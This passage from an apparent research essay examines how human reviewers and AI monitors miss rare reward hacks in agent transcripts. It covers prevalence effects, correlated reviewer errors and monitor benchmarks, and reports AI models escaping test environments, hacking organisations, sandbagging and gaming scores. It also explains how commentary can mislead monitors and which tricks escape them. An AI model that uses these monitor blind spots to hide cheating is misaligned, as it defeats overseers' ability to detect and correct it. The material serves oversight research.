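The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each inserted case, and a report could affect what appeared to be a real patient. Evans and colleagues think this should have made radiologists more careful in the clinic, which would make the result more striking. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not significant. A threshold shift that raised misses from 12% to 30% with no change in ability would have cut false positives from 27% to about 10%. Something else,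 such as interruptions, may have made the clinic readings worse, but 50 healthy cases are too few to tell.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained baggage screeners also miss rare targets. The largest drop in detection comes from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items when their kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because players may have been less familiar with the rarest items, or some of these may have been harder to see.

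The game result concerns how rare each kind of target is, not how rare targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs make the same distinction for mammography in *The ultra-rare-item effect*: about 0.5% of cases have cancer, but one particular sign appears in fewer than 0.05%. Transcript reviewers who find stored test answers every day may be alert and well practised but still overlook an agent that tampers with its own logs, because they have never seen one do it.

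### When sensitivity falls with prevalence

Each draw leads to a catch with probability p × s, so a behaviour that becomes ten times rarer takes ten times as many transcripts to find if s stays the same, and more if s also falls. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of images with a target fell by a factor of 50, from 50% to 1%, but the chance that an image led to a correct report fell by a factor of about 66.

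The game gives a more extreme case. At a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.92, a review needs about 330 draws for a 95% chance of catching at least one target. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone who assumes the same sensitivity will plan for about 3,300 draws, but if sensitivity is only 0.27, the review needs about 11,000.

The error is smaller with the mammography figures. A team that measured s = 0.88 on a balanced set when its real sensitivity was 0.70 would need about a quarter more transcripts than planned. If the effect is this size in transcript review, it matters less than choosing the wrong reading speed, and much less than hacks that reviewers cannot recognise.

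### Tired and distracted readers

Reviewers also get tired, and long sessions with few finds probably make this worse. But tiredness alone does not explain the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took about 80 minutes, with a suggested break after every 200 images. Half of the participants did the rare-target block first and half did it last, and the order made no systematic difference.

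Mind wandering may matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. If they are right, instructions to lower the threshold will help less than the theory suggests, because a reader whose mind is elsewhere has no impression of the passage to compare with any threshold. Mind wandering probably causes misses in text as well, since most people have reached the bottom of a page without taking it in. Shorter sessions or a change of task might help, but a team would have to test this on its own reviewers.

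### From images to transcripts

The numbers from these experiments do not carry over to transcripts. An image search takes seconds and usually ends with a yes or no, while reading a log takes minutes or hours and often requires working out what an agent was trying to do. The threshold shift is more likely to carry over, because it depends on ambiguous evidence and low expectations, and both are common in transcript review. For example, an honest programmer might have written the same suspicious line, and a reviewer who has just cleared 200 logs has good reason to think the line is innocent.

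In one cybersecurity experiment, people handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when only 1% of the emails were attacks. But emails are very short documents, and the participants were dealing with their messages rather than auditing someone else's work.

In direct tests, people who review AI output miss many errors, but the tests don't show that rarity is the reason. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether those were false statements or omissions.

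*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the expected error rate, but its reviewer was a language model. The model checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up the correct figures one line at a time. The experimenters told it how common errors were and measured how thoroughly it checked by counting its lookups. According to the paper, this test shows nothing directly about people.

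To settle the question for transcripts, researchers would have to give reviewers the same hacked logs in two batches, one where half of the logs contain hacks and one where perhaps one in a hundred does. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Until someone does, a team with only a balanced test should treat its result as an upper estimate of s.

### Testing reviewers at realistic rates

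Such a test takes a lot of time because most of the reading goes into harmless logs. With 100 planted hacks at a prevalence of 1%, reviewers have to read 10,000 transcripts, which takes more than 5,000 hours at 22 minutes of reading and 10 minutes of overhead each. Evans and colleagues avoided this extra reading by slowly adding their cases to the radiologists' regular work, and they suggest that clinics could use the method for routine quality checks. A transcript team could do the same, keeping a record of the planted cases so that nobody mistakes them for real incidents. If real hacks occur in 0.1% of the team's transcripts, even a planting rate of 1% makes hacks look ten times more common, so the measured sensitivity could still be somewhat high.

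Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert, especially if they learn afterwards what they missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and more varied targets. Only inserting short bursts of images with many targets, and telling people whether they had answered correctly, increased the detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reported that test images with feedback reduced the effect.

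Epping and colleagues tried a version of this on a commercial platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the images to be labeled showed cancerous cells, but the researchers varied that percentage among the practice images, which came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed them than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. A transcript reviewer could likewise record a 15% suspicion instead of a "no", and the team could decide afterwards how far down a list ranked by probability to reread.

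A team that plants cases and gives reviewers feedback on them measures the sensitivity of reviewers who expect planted cases. The measured sensitivity may not apply to reviews from before the planting began or after it stops.

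## Whether repetition and second readers make up for misses

If a model repeats a hack, reviewers get several chances to recognise it, and if two people read the same transcript, one may notice what the other overlooked. The usual calculation for both cases multiplies the probabilities of the separate misses, which is correct only if the misses are independent. A reviewer who overlooks a hack because of an interruption will probably recognise a later instance, but one who does not know that this kind of hack exists will miss every instance.

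### Ten instances of one hack

Suppose a model has one recurring hack, and a team's random sample contains ten instances of it on average. The team has measured its reviewers' sensitivity at 0.4. If they recognise each kind of hack 40% of the time, they catch four instances on average, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%.

But a sensitivity of 0.4 can also mean that the reviewers recognise half of the kinds of hack 80% of the time and never recognise the other half. They are then practically certain to catch the model's hack if it is a kind they can recognise, and have no chance otherwise. A team that does not know which kind it is has about a 50% chance of catching it, and reading more transcripts does not raise that chance.

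The table below compares these two teams with a third, whose reviewers recognise half the kinds 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. All three teams have an average sensitivity of 0.4.

| Instances in the sample, on average | s = 0.4 for every kind | s = 0.7 or 0.1 | s = 0.8 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 70% | 57% | 45% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 98% | 50% |

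With one instance in the sample, the teams do about equally well because there is hardly any repetition. The gap between them widens with more instances. The team in the middle column can still make up for its weakness by reading more, but it needs about 23 instances in its sample for a 95% chance of a catch, while a team that is equally sensitive to every kind needs 7.5.

The example depends on the model having a single hack. If the ten bad transcripts were an even mixture of kinds the reviewers recognise and kinds they don't, the team would still catch four on average and have a 98% chance of catching at least one, but it would catch only the kinds it already recognised. A team can therefore find hacks regularly and still have no chance of finding others that are just as common.

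The overestimate follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages. Let m be the average number of instances in the sample. The chance of at least one catch, 1 − e^(−ms), rises quickly at first as s increases and then levels off. For any curve that bends this way, the average height over several values of s is at most the height at the average s:

average of (1 − e^(−ms)) ≤ 1 − e^(−m × average s)

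The two sides of the inequality are equal only if s is the same for every kind of hack. Otherwise, a team that puts its average sensitivity into the formula overestimates its chance of detection. For the same reason, a team that is unsure whether its sensitivity is 0.2 or 0.8 should not plan its sample as if it were 0.5.

### Two readers who find the same things hard

Differences between hacks also make a second reader less useful. Suppose two people read the same transcripts without conferring, and each recognises 60% of the hacks. If their misses are independent, both miss a given hack with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%.

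Now suppose half of the hacks are easy and half are hard. Each reader recognises 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which is still 60% on average. Two readers together catch 99% of the easy hacks (1 − 0.1²) but only 51% of the hard ones (1 − 0.7²), or 75% overall.

The second reader adds less even though the readers have not influenced each other, because the hacks the first one misses are mostly hard. Out of 100 hacks, the first reader misses 5 easy ones and 35 hard ones. The second recognises 15 of these 40, or 37.5%, but would recognise 60% of the full 100.

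Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that the same thing happens when people look for software faults. If they apply one method twice, the probability that both attempts miss a randomly chosen fault is

(average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

The variance measures how much the faults differ in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard hacks, it is 0.09, so the readers both miss 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 of the hacks. Since a variance cannot be negative, a team that assumes independence will correctly estimate how much two similar readers both miss if all faults are equally difficult, and will underestimate it otherwise.

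### Repeated inspection of metal parts

Engineers who inspect metal for cracks make the same mistake. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* describes how people assume that if one inspection detects 90% of flaws, two will detect 99%. It rejects this calculation because looking at one thing twice is hardly the same as looking at two independent things. It also claims that repeated inspections do not improve the probability of detection at all, which is too strong as a general rule, since the second reader in the example above raised it from 60% to 75%. A second look is useless only when it is bound to give the same result as the first, for instance because a crack is too small for the instrument.

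The problem also affects how teams measure sensitivity. The damage-tolerance handbook published by AFGROW explains how to test inspectors on metal specimens with known cracks. It warns that inspecting n cracks k times each is not equivalent to inspecting n × k different cracks, even if all the inspections are independent, because repeating an inspection doesn't measure how cracks differ from one another. Similarly, a team that plants 20 hacks and gives them to five reviewers has 100 readings but only 20 hacks. If most of the 20 happen to be easy to spot, adding reviewers will not correct the sensitivity estimate.

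Repeated inspections can still be informative. In *Analysis of Reliability and Effectiveness of Repeated Inspections*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined data from eddy-current testing, which finds cracks by how they disturb electric currents in metal. They note that an inspector's earlier results may influence later ones. Combining two sets of inspections that were not independent still reduced the uncertainty about the probability of detection.

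### Double reading of mammograms

In many breast cancer screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In Denmark, the two readers code each mammogram independently and discuss any disagreement, sometimes with a third reader. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) studied 54,808 women screened there, following them for up to two years to find cancers that the screening had missed.

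The first reader's sensitivity was 65.6%, the second's was 61.6%, and their sensitivity after discussion was 72.0%. If their misses had been independent and a flag from either had been enough, the two readers would have caught about 87% of the cancers. The discussions explain only a little of the shortfall, because the two readers together had flagged at most 434 of the 578 cancers, or 75%, before any discussion. The second reader flagged only about a quarter of the cancers that the first had missed.

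Some of the missed cancers may have been invisible at screening or have developed afterwards, and no second reader could have found those. The equivalent in transcript review is a hack that leaves no evidence in the transcript.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, found a somewhat larger benefit in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each of 99,013 screenings without knowing each other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman for further tests if either of them flagged her mammogram. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second added 82. Another 162 were diagnosed between screenings. The second reader therefore found about a third of the cancers the first had missed, but also caused 530 more women who did not have cancer to be recalled.

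Coolen and colleagues also caution that radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If people take less care when they know somebody else will check their work, comparing one reader with two inside a double-reading programme overstates the second reader's usefulness. A transcript team could have the same problem.

The choice of second reader also matters. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared pairs formed from eight Dutch radiologists. Double reading with discussion raised average sensitivity only from 63.9% to 68.6%, but the two specialised breast radiologists in the group detected 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found.

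In the transcript audits by Shenoy and colleagues, the individual miss rate was 74%. If misses had been independent, about 41% of the flaws would have escaped every auditor in transcripts with three auditors, and about 16% in transcripts with six. The actual share that escaped every auditor was 48%. Some flaws were evidently much harder to find than others, and adding a few more auditors of the same kind would probably not have revealed many of the harder ones.

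### Estimating what both readers missed

Two readers can also help a team estimate how many hacks nobody has found, using a method from biology called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

With transcripts, the first reader's finds take the place of the marked fish. Suppose reader A finds 30 hacks, reader B finds 24 in the same transcripts, and 18 of these are the same. B found 18 of A's 30 hacks, so B's sensitivity appears to be 60%. If B's 24 finds are 60% of all the hacks, there are 40 in total. The general formula is

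estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds

which gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two readers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hacks between them, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. The method needs no planted cases, and it gives an estimate of each reader's sensitivity as well (A found 18 of B's 24, or 75%).

However, the formula assumes every hack is equally easy to find. Suppose the transcripts also contain 20 hacks of a kind that neither reader can recognise. The readers find the same hacks as before, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60 and the readers have missed 24.

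The estimate is also too low if some hacks are merely harder to recognise than others. Suppose the two readers who recognise 90% of easy hacks and 30% of hard ones review transcripts containing 100 hacks, half of each kind. On average, each reader finds 60 hacks and 45 of these are found by both, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together they have found 75, so the team concludes that 5 remain when 25 do. The team also estimates each reader's sensitivity at 75% instead of 60%. Both errors occur because the hacks found by both readers are mostly easy ones, which makes the readers seem more thorough than they are.

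The Danish mammograms show how large the error can be in practice. The overlap between the two readers implies a total of 435 to 448 cancers, of which they together missed 10 to 14. These ranges depend on how often both had flagged a cancer that they dismissed after discussion. The follow-up found 578 cancers, so they missed around 150, although some of those may not have been visible at screening.

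Software engineers have tested the method on documents with known defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used results from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had inspected several requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 defects each. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these inspectors and compared six versions of the estimate with the true number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. With three inspectors, the best version was still typically 27% below the true number, and the researchers found no version satisfactory with fewer than four. With four or more, the versions that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did best on average, though some of them occasionally gave estimates that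 were far too high.

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on earlier inspections. In *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling*, Bonett and Woodward (1994) describe a method in which several inspectors work in turn, each marking or correcting the defects they find. In one of their calculations, a product has 100 defects, and each inspector has a 0.3 probability of detecting each of the harder ones and a 0.9 probability of detecting each of the easier ones, but the estimate is only 86.5. They suggest sorting defects into classes of similar difficulty and estimating each class separately.

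Sorting the hacks into easy and hard gives the correct total in the example with 100 hacks. Each reader finds 45 of the easy hacks and they share 40.5 on average, which gives an estimate of 50. Each finds 15 of the hard ones and they share 4.5, which also gives 50. But a team can only sort the hacks it has found, so the estimate leaves out any kind that neither reader can recognise.

If the readers have different strengths, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose reader A recognises 90% of the first 50 hacks and 30% of the other 50, while reader B does the reverse. They have only 27 finds in common, and the formula gives 133 hacks instead of 100. A small overlap can mean either that many hacks remain unfound or that the readers are good at finding different hacks.

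### Readers with different blind spots

The same two readers do very well at catching hacks. Each hack has one reader who misses it 10% of the time and another who misses it 70% of the time, so both miss it only 7% of the time. Together they catch 93%, compared with 84% for independent readers and 75% for readers with the same strengths. In Littlewood and colleagues' analysis, the probability that two different methods both miss a fault is

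A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same faults. It is negative if each tends to find what the other misses, in which case the pair catches more faults than it would if their misses were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues tested this with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained one group of computer science students to check code by reading it and another to test it by running it, then gave both groups two programs. Each program contained eight faults of kinds that had occurred in real signalling projects. In the second program, about 94% of the testers missed one of the faults, but only 15% of the code readers did. The code readers did worse on another fault, which 81% of them missed, compared with 28% of the testers.

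From these miss rates, the researchers calculated what share of the faults different pairs would leave in the second program. Two code readers would leave 25.3% and two testers 32.9%, but one of each would leave only 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent. In the first program, a mixed pair would leave 19.9%, slightly more than independence predicts. In both programs, the mixed pair would leave fewer faults than two people using the same method, even though the testers were less effective than the code readers on average.

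A transcript team could try something similar by having one person follow the agent's reasoning and another examine the files it changed. The second person might catch a hack that the first missed because the agent's explanation made it look harmless.

The team can also split the sample among several reviewers, without reading any transcript twice. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of knowing a given trick, and recognises 80% of its instances if they do. If one person reads the whole sample, which contains ten instances, the chance of catching at least one is about 50%. If five people each read a fifth of the sample, the chance rises to about 92% for the same total amount of reading. This works only if the five know different tricks. If they all learned from the same guidelines, they may all miss the same tricks, and the chance stays near 50%.

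Language models are a cheap way to add readers, but they often make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics, in which n votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. By this formula, nine votes are worth two when the average correlation is about 0.44.

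Researchers disagree about how much it helps to combine models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so they may both be right. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well models interpret their teammates' behaviour, mixing models removed errors specific to one model but not errors on cases that were difficult across models. The problem may also be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. None of these results comes from people or models searching agent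 transcripts for hacks, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

### A new question or a lucky find

A team can sometimes overcome a blind spot by having the same readers look for something different. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet from inside test environments. The earliest incident dated from April, as Willison (2026) points out in *30th July 2026*.

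The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and a search with the right question found them in about a day. This shows that a team can benefit from a discovery made elsewhere, even if its own reviewers would not have thought to look for the same thing. Earlier reviewers may never have opened those transcripts, so we can't conclude that they read them and missed the problem. Even with the right question, the search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

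A single lucky find can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues found gutted test files in their random sample, which led them to about 4,100 shortcuts of the same type. One rule had caused nearly all of the earlier misses, so the misses were almost perfectly dependent, but after the first find the remaining shortcuts were easy to find because they were so alike.

A recurring hack is therefore more likely to be caught eventually than the example with s = 0 suggests. Reviewers may have a small chance of recognising even an unfamiliar trick, perhaps because one agent describes it unusually openly, and they need to succeed only once. But if they recognise one instance in a hundred, and these successes are independent, the sample has to contain about 300 instances for a 95% chance of a catch. A team that reads 0.1% of its transcripts would reach that number only after the model had used the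 hack about 300,000 times.

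## Whether machine screening removes the problem

A monitor can read every transcript in a pool, which brings the sampling rate close to 1. But people still have to confirm what the monitor flags, and they can rarely open every flagged transcript. Screening therefore moves the sampling to a later stage, after the monitor has missed some of the bad transcripts.

### A longer product

Without a monitor, the chance of catching a given bad transcript is f × s. Some teams use two machine readers, a cheap filter for the whole pool and a more careful model that checks the filter's flags. With people at the end, the product has five factors:

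chance of a catch = share of transcripts screened × first filter's sensitivity × second reader's sensitivity × share of flags people open × human sensitivity

Suppose the screening covers 90% of transcripts, the filter flags 85% of the bad ones, the second reader upholds 90% of those flags, people open 40% of the transcripts still flagged, and they recognise the hack in 60% of those they open. The chance of catching a bad transcript is then 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 17%. The process misses about five in six bad transcripts, even though none of the five rates looks disastrous on its own.

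Each factor applies only to the bad transcripts that reach its stage, so it can differ from a figure measured on a general test set. The reviewer in the previous section recognises 90% of easy hacks and 30% of hard ones. If the monitor flags 95% of the easy hacks and 75% of the hard ones, the reviewer recognises about 64% of the flagged hacks instead of 60%. The review then catches slightly more hacks than multiplying the overall rates would predict, but about four fifths of those it catches are easy ones.

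A second machine reader that checks only the transcripts the first one flagged cannot recover anything the first one missed, whereas a second person who reads all the same transcripts as the first person can. The second machine reader will also discard a few real cases. It is useful because it removes false alarms, so people can read a larger share of the remaining flagged transcripts.

### Spending 2,000 human readings

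A hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 transcripts includes 1,000 that contain a hack. A monitor reads the whole pool and flags 85% of the transcripts with hacks and 5% of the others, which makes 850 correct flags and 49,950 false ones. At half an hour each, one person working full time would need about 14 years to read all 50,800 flagged transcripts. The team has time to read only 2,000, and its reviewers recognise 60% of the hacks they read.

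If the team reads 2,000 randomly chosen flagged transcripts, about 33 contain hacks, and the reviewers recognise 20. In a random sample of 2,000 from the whole pool, two transcripts would contain hacks on average, and the reviewers would recognise 1.2. With the monitor, the team finds about 17 times as many hacks for the same amount of reading, but this is still only 2% of the hacks.

The monitor flags about 50,000 transcripts, and people open 4% of them. If the pool contains a single bad transcript, the chance of catching it is 0.85 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 2%, compared with 0.12% for the random sample. The team would miss it 98% of the time, even though the monitor would probably have flagged it.

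When a monitor flags far more transcripts than reviewers read, reducing false alarms helps more than improving sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 100% while still flagging 5% of harmless transcripts would increase the number of cases found from 20 to about 24. Keeping sensitivity at 85% and halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would increase it to about 39.

A team can also use its 2,000 readings on the transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. The gain depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose they follow the bell curves from the section on reporting thresholds, with the averages far enough apart (d′ = 2.68) that the screen catches 85% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate. The 2,000 highest-scoring transcripts would then include about 395 hacks, and the reviewers would recognise about 240 of them.

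The table compares these choices, assuming that the second machine reader upholds 90% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Where the 2,000 transcripts come from | Hacks opened | Hacks recognised | Chance of a catch if only one transcript is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 2 | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| Random sample of the flags | 33 | 20 | 2% |
| Random sample of flags upheld by a second machine | 266 | 159 | 18% |
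| Highest suspicion scores | 395 | 237 | 25% |

The last two rows are optimistic. A second reader built on the same model as the first may accept many of the same false alarms. An actual monitor may also give its highest scores to more harmless transcripts than a bell curve predicts, and even a small difference there matters in a pool this large.

Ranking also puts blatant hacks at the top of the list, so reviewers may never reach a subtle hack in the middle, even if it is more serious. A team that wants to know about subtle hacks has to set aside some of its readings for transcripts with lower scores.

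The transcripts the monitor did not flag are harder to check. In the example, 150 hacks remain among about 949,000 unflagged transcripts, or 1 in 6,300. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 60% would have to read about 32,000 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one hack. Spot checks can reveal a large gap in the monitor's coverage, but they are a very slow way to measure how often it misses rare hacks.

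### How many hacks monitors catch

The 85% in the example is the midpoint of the 80% to 90% that the best monitors caught in METR's tests on MALT. Those tests used only the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed. For reward hacking, the best monitor had an AUC of 0.96, meaning it scored a random hacked run higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time. For sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, the best AUC was 0.91.

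METR concludes that monitors like these can be useful if people have time to review some false positives, but still have significant room for improvement if a team can accept very few. It also says that a strong result on MALT, where most of the problematic runs were prompted, is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found that monitors did much worse. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 programming transcripts, 249 of them harmless and the rest covering 54 kinds of hack. Claude Code generated the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks emerge gradually and avoid obvious ones, and three software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared them in groups.

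These percentages are macro F1 scores, which Deshpande and colleagues call detection rates. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms and gives equal weight to the hacked and harmless transcripts, so it is not the share of hacks caught. On this dataset, a monitor that called every transcript harmless would score about 33%, so 45% is a poor result. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged transcripts one at a time, it never flagged a harmless one, but it missed a great many hacks.

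Comparison probably helps because a hack stands out beside honest attempts. The models were also better at naming the type of hack when 90% of a group was harmless than when 25% was. People in the visual search experiments did worse as targets became rarer, but even the rarest condition here had one hack in ten transcripts. Comparison may help less when a model uses the same trick in nearly every attempt at a task, because those attempts will offer little contrast.

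HackBench tests whether a monitor can find the hacking commands in a very long transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* gave eight models the full record of each run, with the commands numbered, and asked which commands were hacks. Claude Opus 5 did best. It found 72.6% of the hacking commands in an average transcript, and 69.7% of the commands it named were hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.6%, but only 54.8% of the commands it named were hacks. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, found 33.0%.

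All 169 HackBench transcripts contain a hack, so the test gives no false positive rate for harmless transcripts, and its results cannot be used directly in the worked example. HackBench may also make monitors look better than they are. The researchers found candidates for the 41 naturally occurring hacks by screening transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, so natural hacks that a language model cannot detect are less likely to be in the set.

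If the monitor locates the hack, a reviewer knows which of 264 commands to examine and may need minutes instead of hours, so the team can check more flagged transcripts. But if the monitor flags a bad transcript for the wrong reason, a reviewer who examines only the command it names will probably clear the transcript. The human sensitivity in the product therefore depends on whether the monitor identified the right command.

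### What the agent's commentary does to a monitor

Monitors often read what the agent wrote about its work as well as what it did. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) measured how much reading the agent's account helps. The researchers took tasks from public tests of command-line agents and told three leading models to look for ways to pass without solving the tasks as intended. This produced 3,632 confirmed hacks on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then scored how suspicious three versions of each hack looked, and the researchers compared the scores with those of 2,352 legitimate runs.

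| What the monitor saw of each hack | Caught at 5% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full commentary and actions | 82% | 0.97 |
| Commentary rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 62% | 0.95 |
| Actions and their results only | 44% | 0.92 |

The share of hacks caught falls by nearly half, although the AUC falls by only 0.05. AUC averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms for a large pool. In the worked example, a monitor that catches 44% of hacks instead of 85% would find about 10 cases instead of 20.

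The drop may differ for other agents. These agents had instructions to cheat, so they may have discussed cheating more openly than an agent that starts cheating on its own. The legitimate runs also appear to have kept their commentary in all three comparisons, since their average score is identical in each. A fairer test would remove the commentary from both groups.

Commentary can also hide misbehaviour. Anthropic's new offline monitor, which reads transcripts after a run is over, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and kept the actions and their results.

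The same monitor flagged the attack by Anthropic's internal research model, but probably would not have done so if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the actions and their results alone may not have shown that the attack had harmed anyone. In MALT, access to reasoning was also important for detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

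These results are compatible if the effect of the agent's commentary depends on what the agent writes. An agent that admits to cheating makes the monitor's job easier, while one that has convinced itself the cheating is justified makes it harder. A team could run the monitor both with and without the commentary and flag a transcript if either run finds it suspicious. This would have caught both of Anthropic's cases, but it could as much as double the false alarms.

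The user in a transcript can also mislead a monitor. Deshpande and colleagues found that when the user missed a hack and accepted the work, models often treated this as proof that nothing was wrong. The models made the same mistake when the agent was open about a shortcut.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tricks

A monitor has to tell cheating from ordinary failure, because an honest agent can also end up with a score it doesn't deserve. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small test of this problem in which an agent had to match orders with delivery records. Its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. An honest agent could get the same score by recording the wrong quantities by mistake and marking every order complete.

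In 60 runs, a small language model attempted to cheat 14 times and failed honestly 35 times. When the same model acted as the monitor, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts with one prompt but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With a different prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. Because there were only 14 attempts, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 39% to 84%.

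A team that measures false alarms only on successful, honest runs will underestimate how many flags it gets. If the real false positive rate in the worked example were 10% instead of 5%, the number of cases found would fall from 20 to 10.

Kezendirane also tested a trick that none of the prompts mentioned. The agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders while some required ones remained unfinished. Gemini usually described this correctly, but it flagged none of the 5 runs in the first test or the 25 in a repeat, although one of the prompts defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without corresponding progress. In the first test, every suspicion score for this trick was 0.10 or lower, so a reviewer working down a ranked list would have reached these runs last.

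A simple program with two rules caught all 14 attempts at the two known ways of cheating and raised one false alarm. Fixed rules cost little to run and do not depend on the agent's explanations, so a team should use them wherever it can write them. The main reason to add a language model is to find cheating that the rules don't cover, and Gemini failed to do this. The study is small and uses a very simple task, but the failure was consistent. Its transcripts were also short, and Kezendirane notes that Martin and Roger (2026) found leading monitors miss subtly dangerous actions more often after a long stretch of harmless activity.

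The performance of Anthropic's other monitors also depended on what their designers anticipated. Its new blocking monitors, built after the July incidents to stop escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behaviour in those incidents, though a monitor will usually do well on the cases that prompted its design. Another classifier, which stops Claude Code from taking dangerous actions, would have blocked 66% of the Mythos 5 actions and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier has instructions to allow.

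The classifiers that keep the public from using Claude for cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents. They flagged each one within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. But they would also flag legitimate exercises, and Anthropic does not use them in its hacking tests because they trigger so often.

A monitor can also lose sensitivity while a model is training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works once a model trains against it.

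### People who check the flags

In the worked example, about 1 flag in 60 is correct. That is far better than 1 transcript in 1,000, but a reviewer who dismissed every flag would still be right 98% of the time. After dozens of false alarms, a reviewer may start to assume the next flag is false too.

Anthropic had trouble at this stage with its training environments, the tasks and graders it uses to train its models. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to check whether each flag was right. Reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged over 10% of them for problems.

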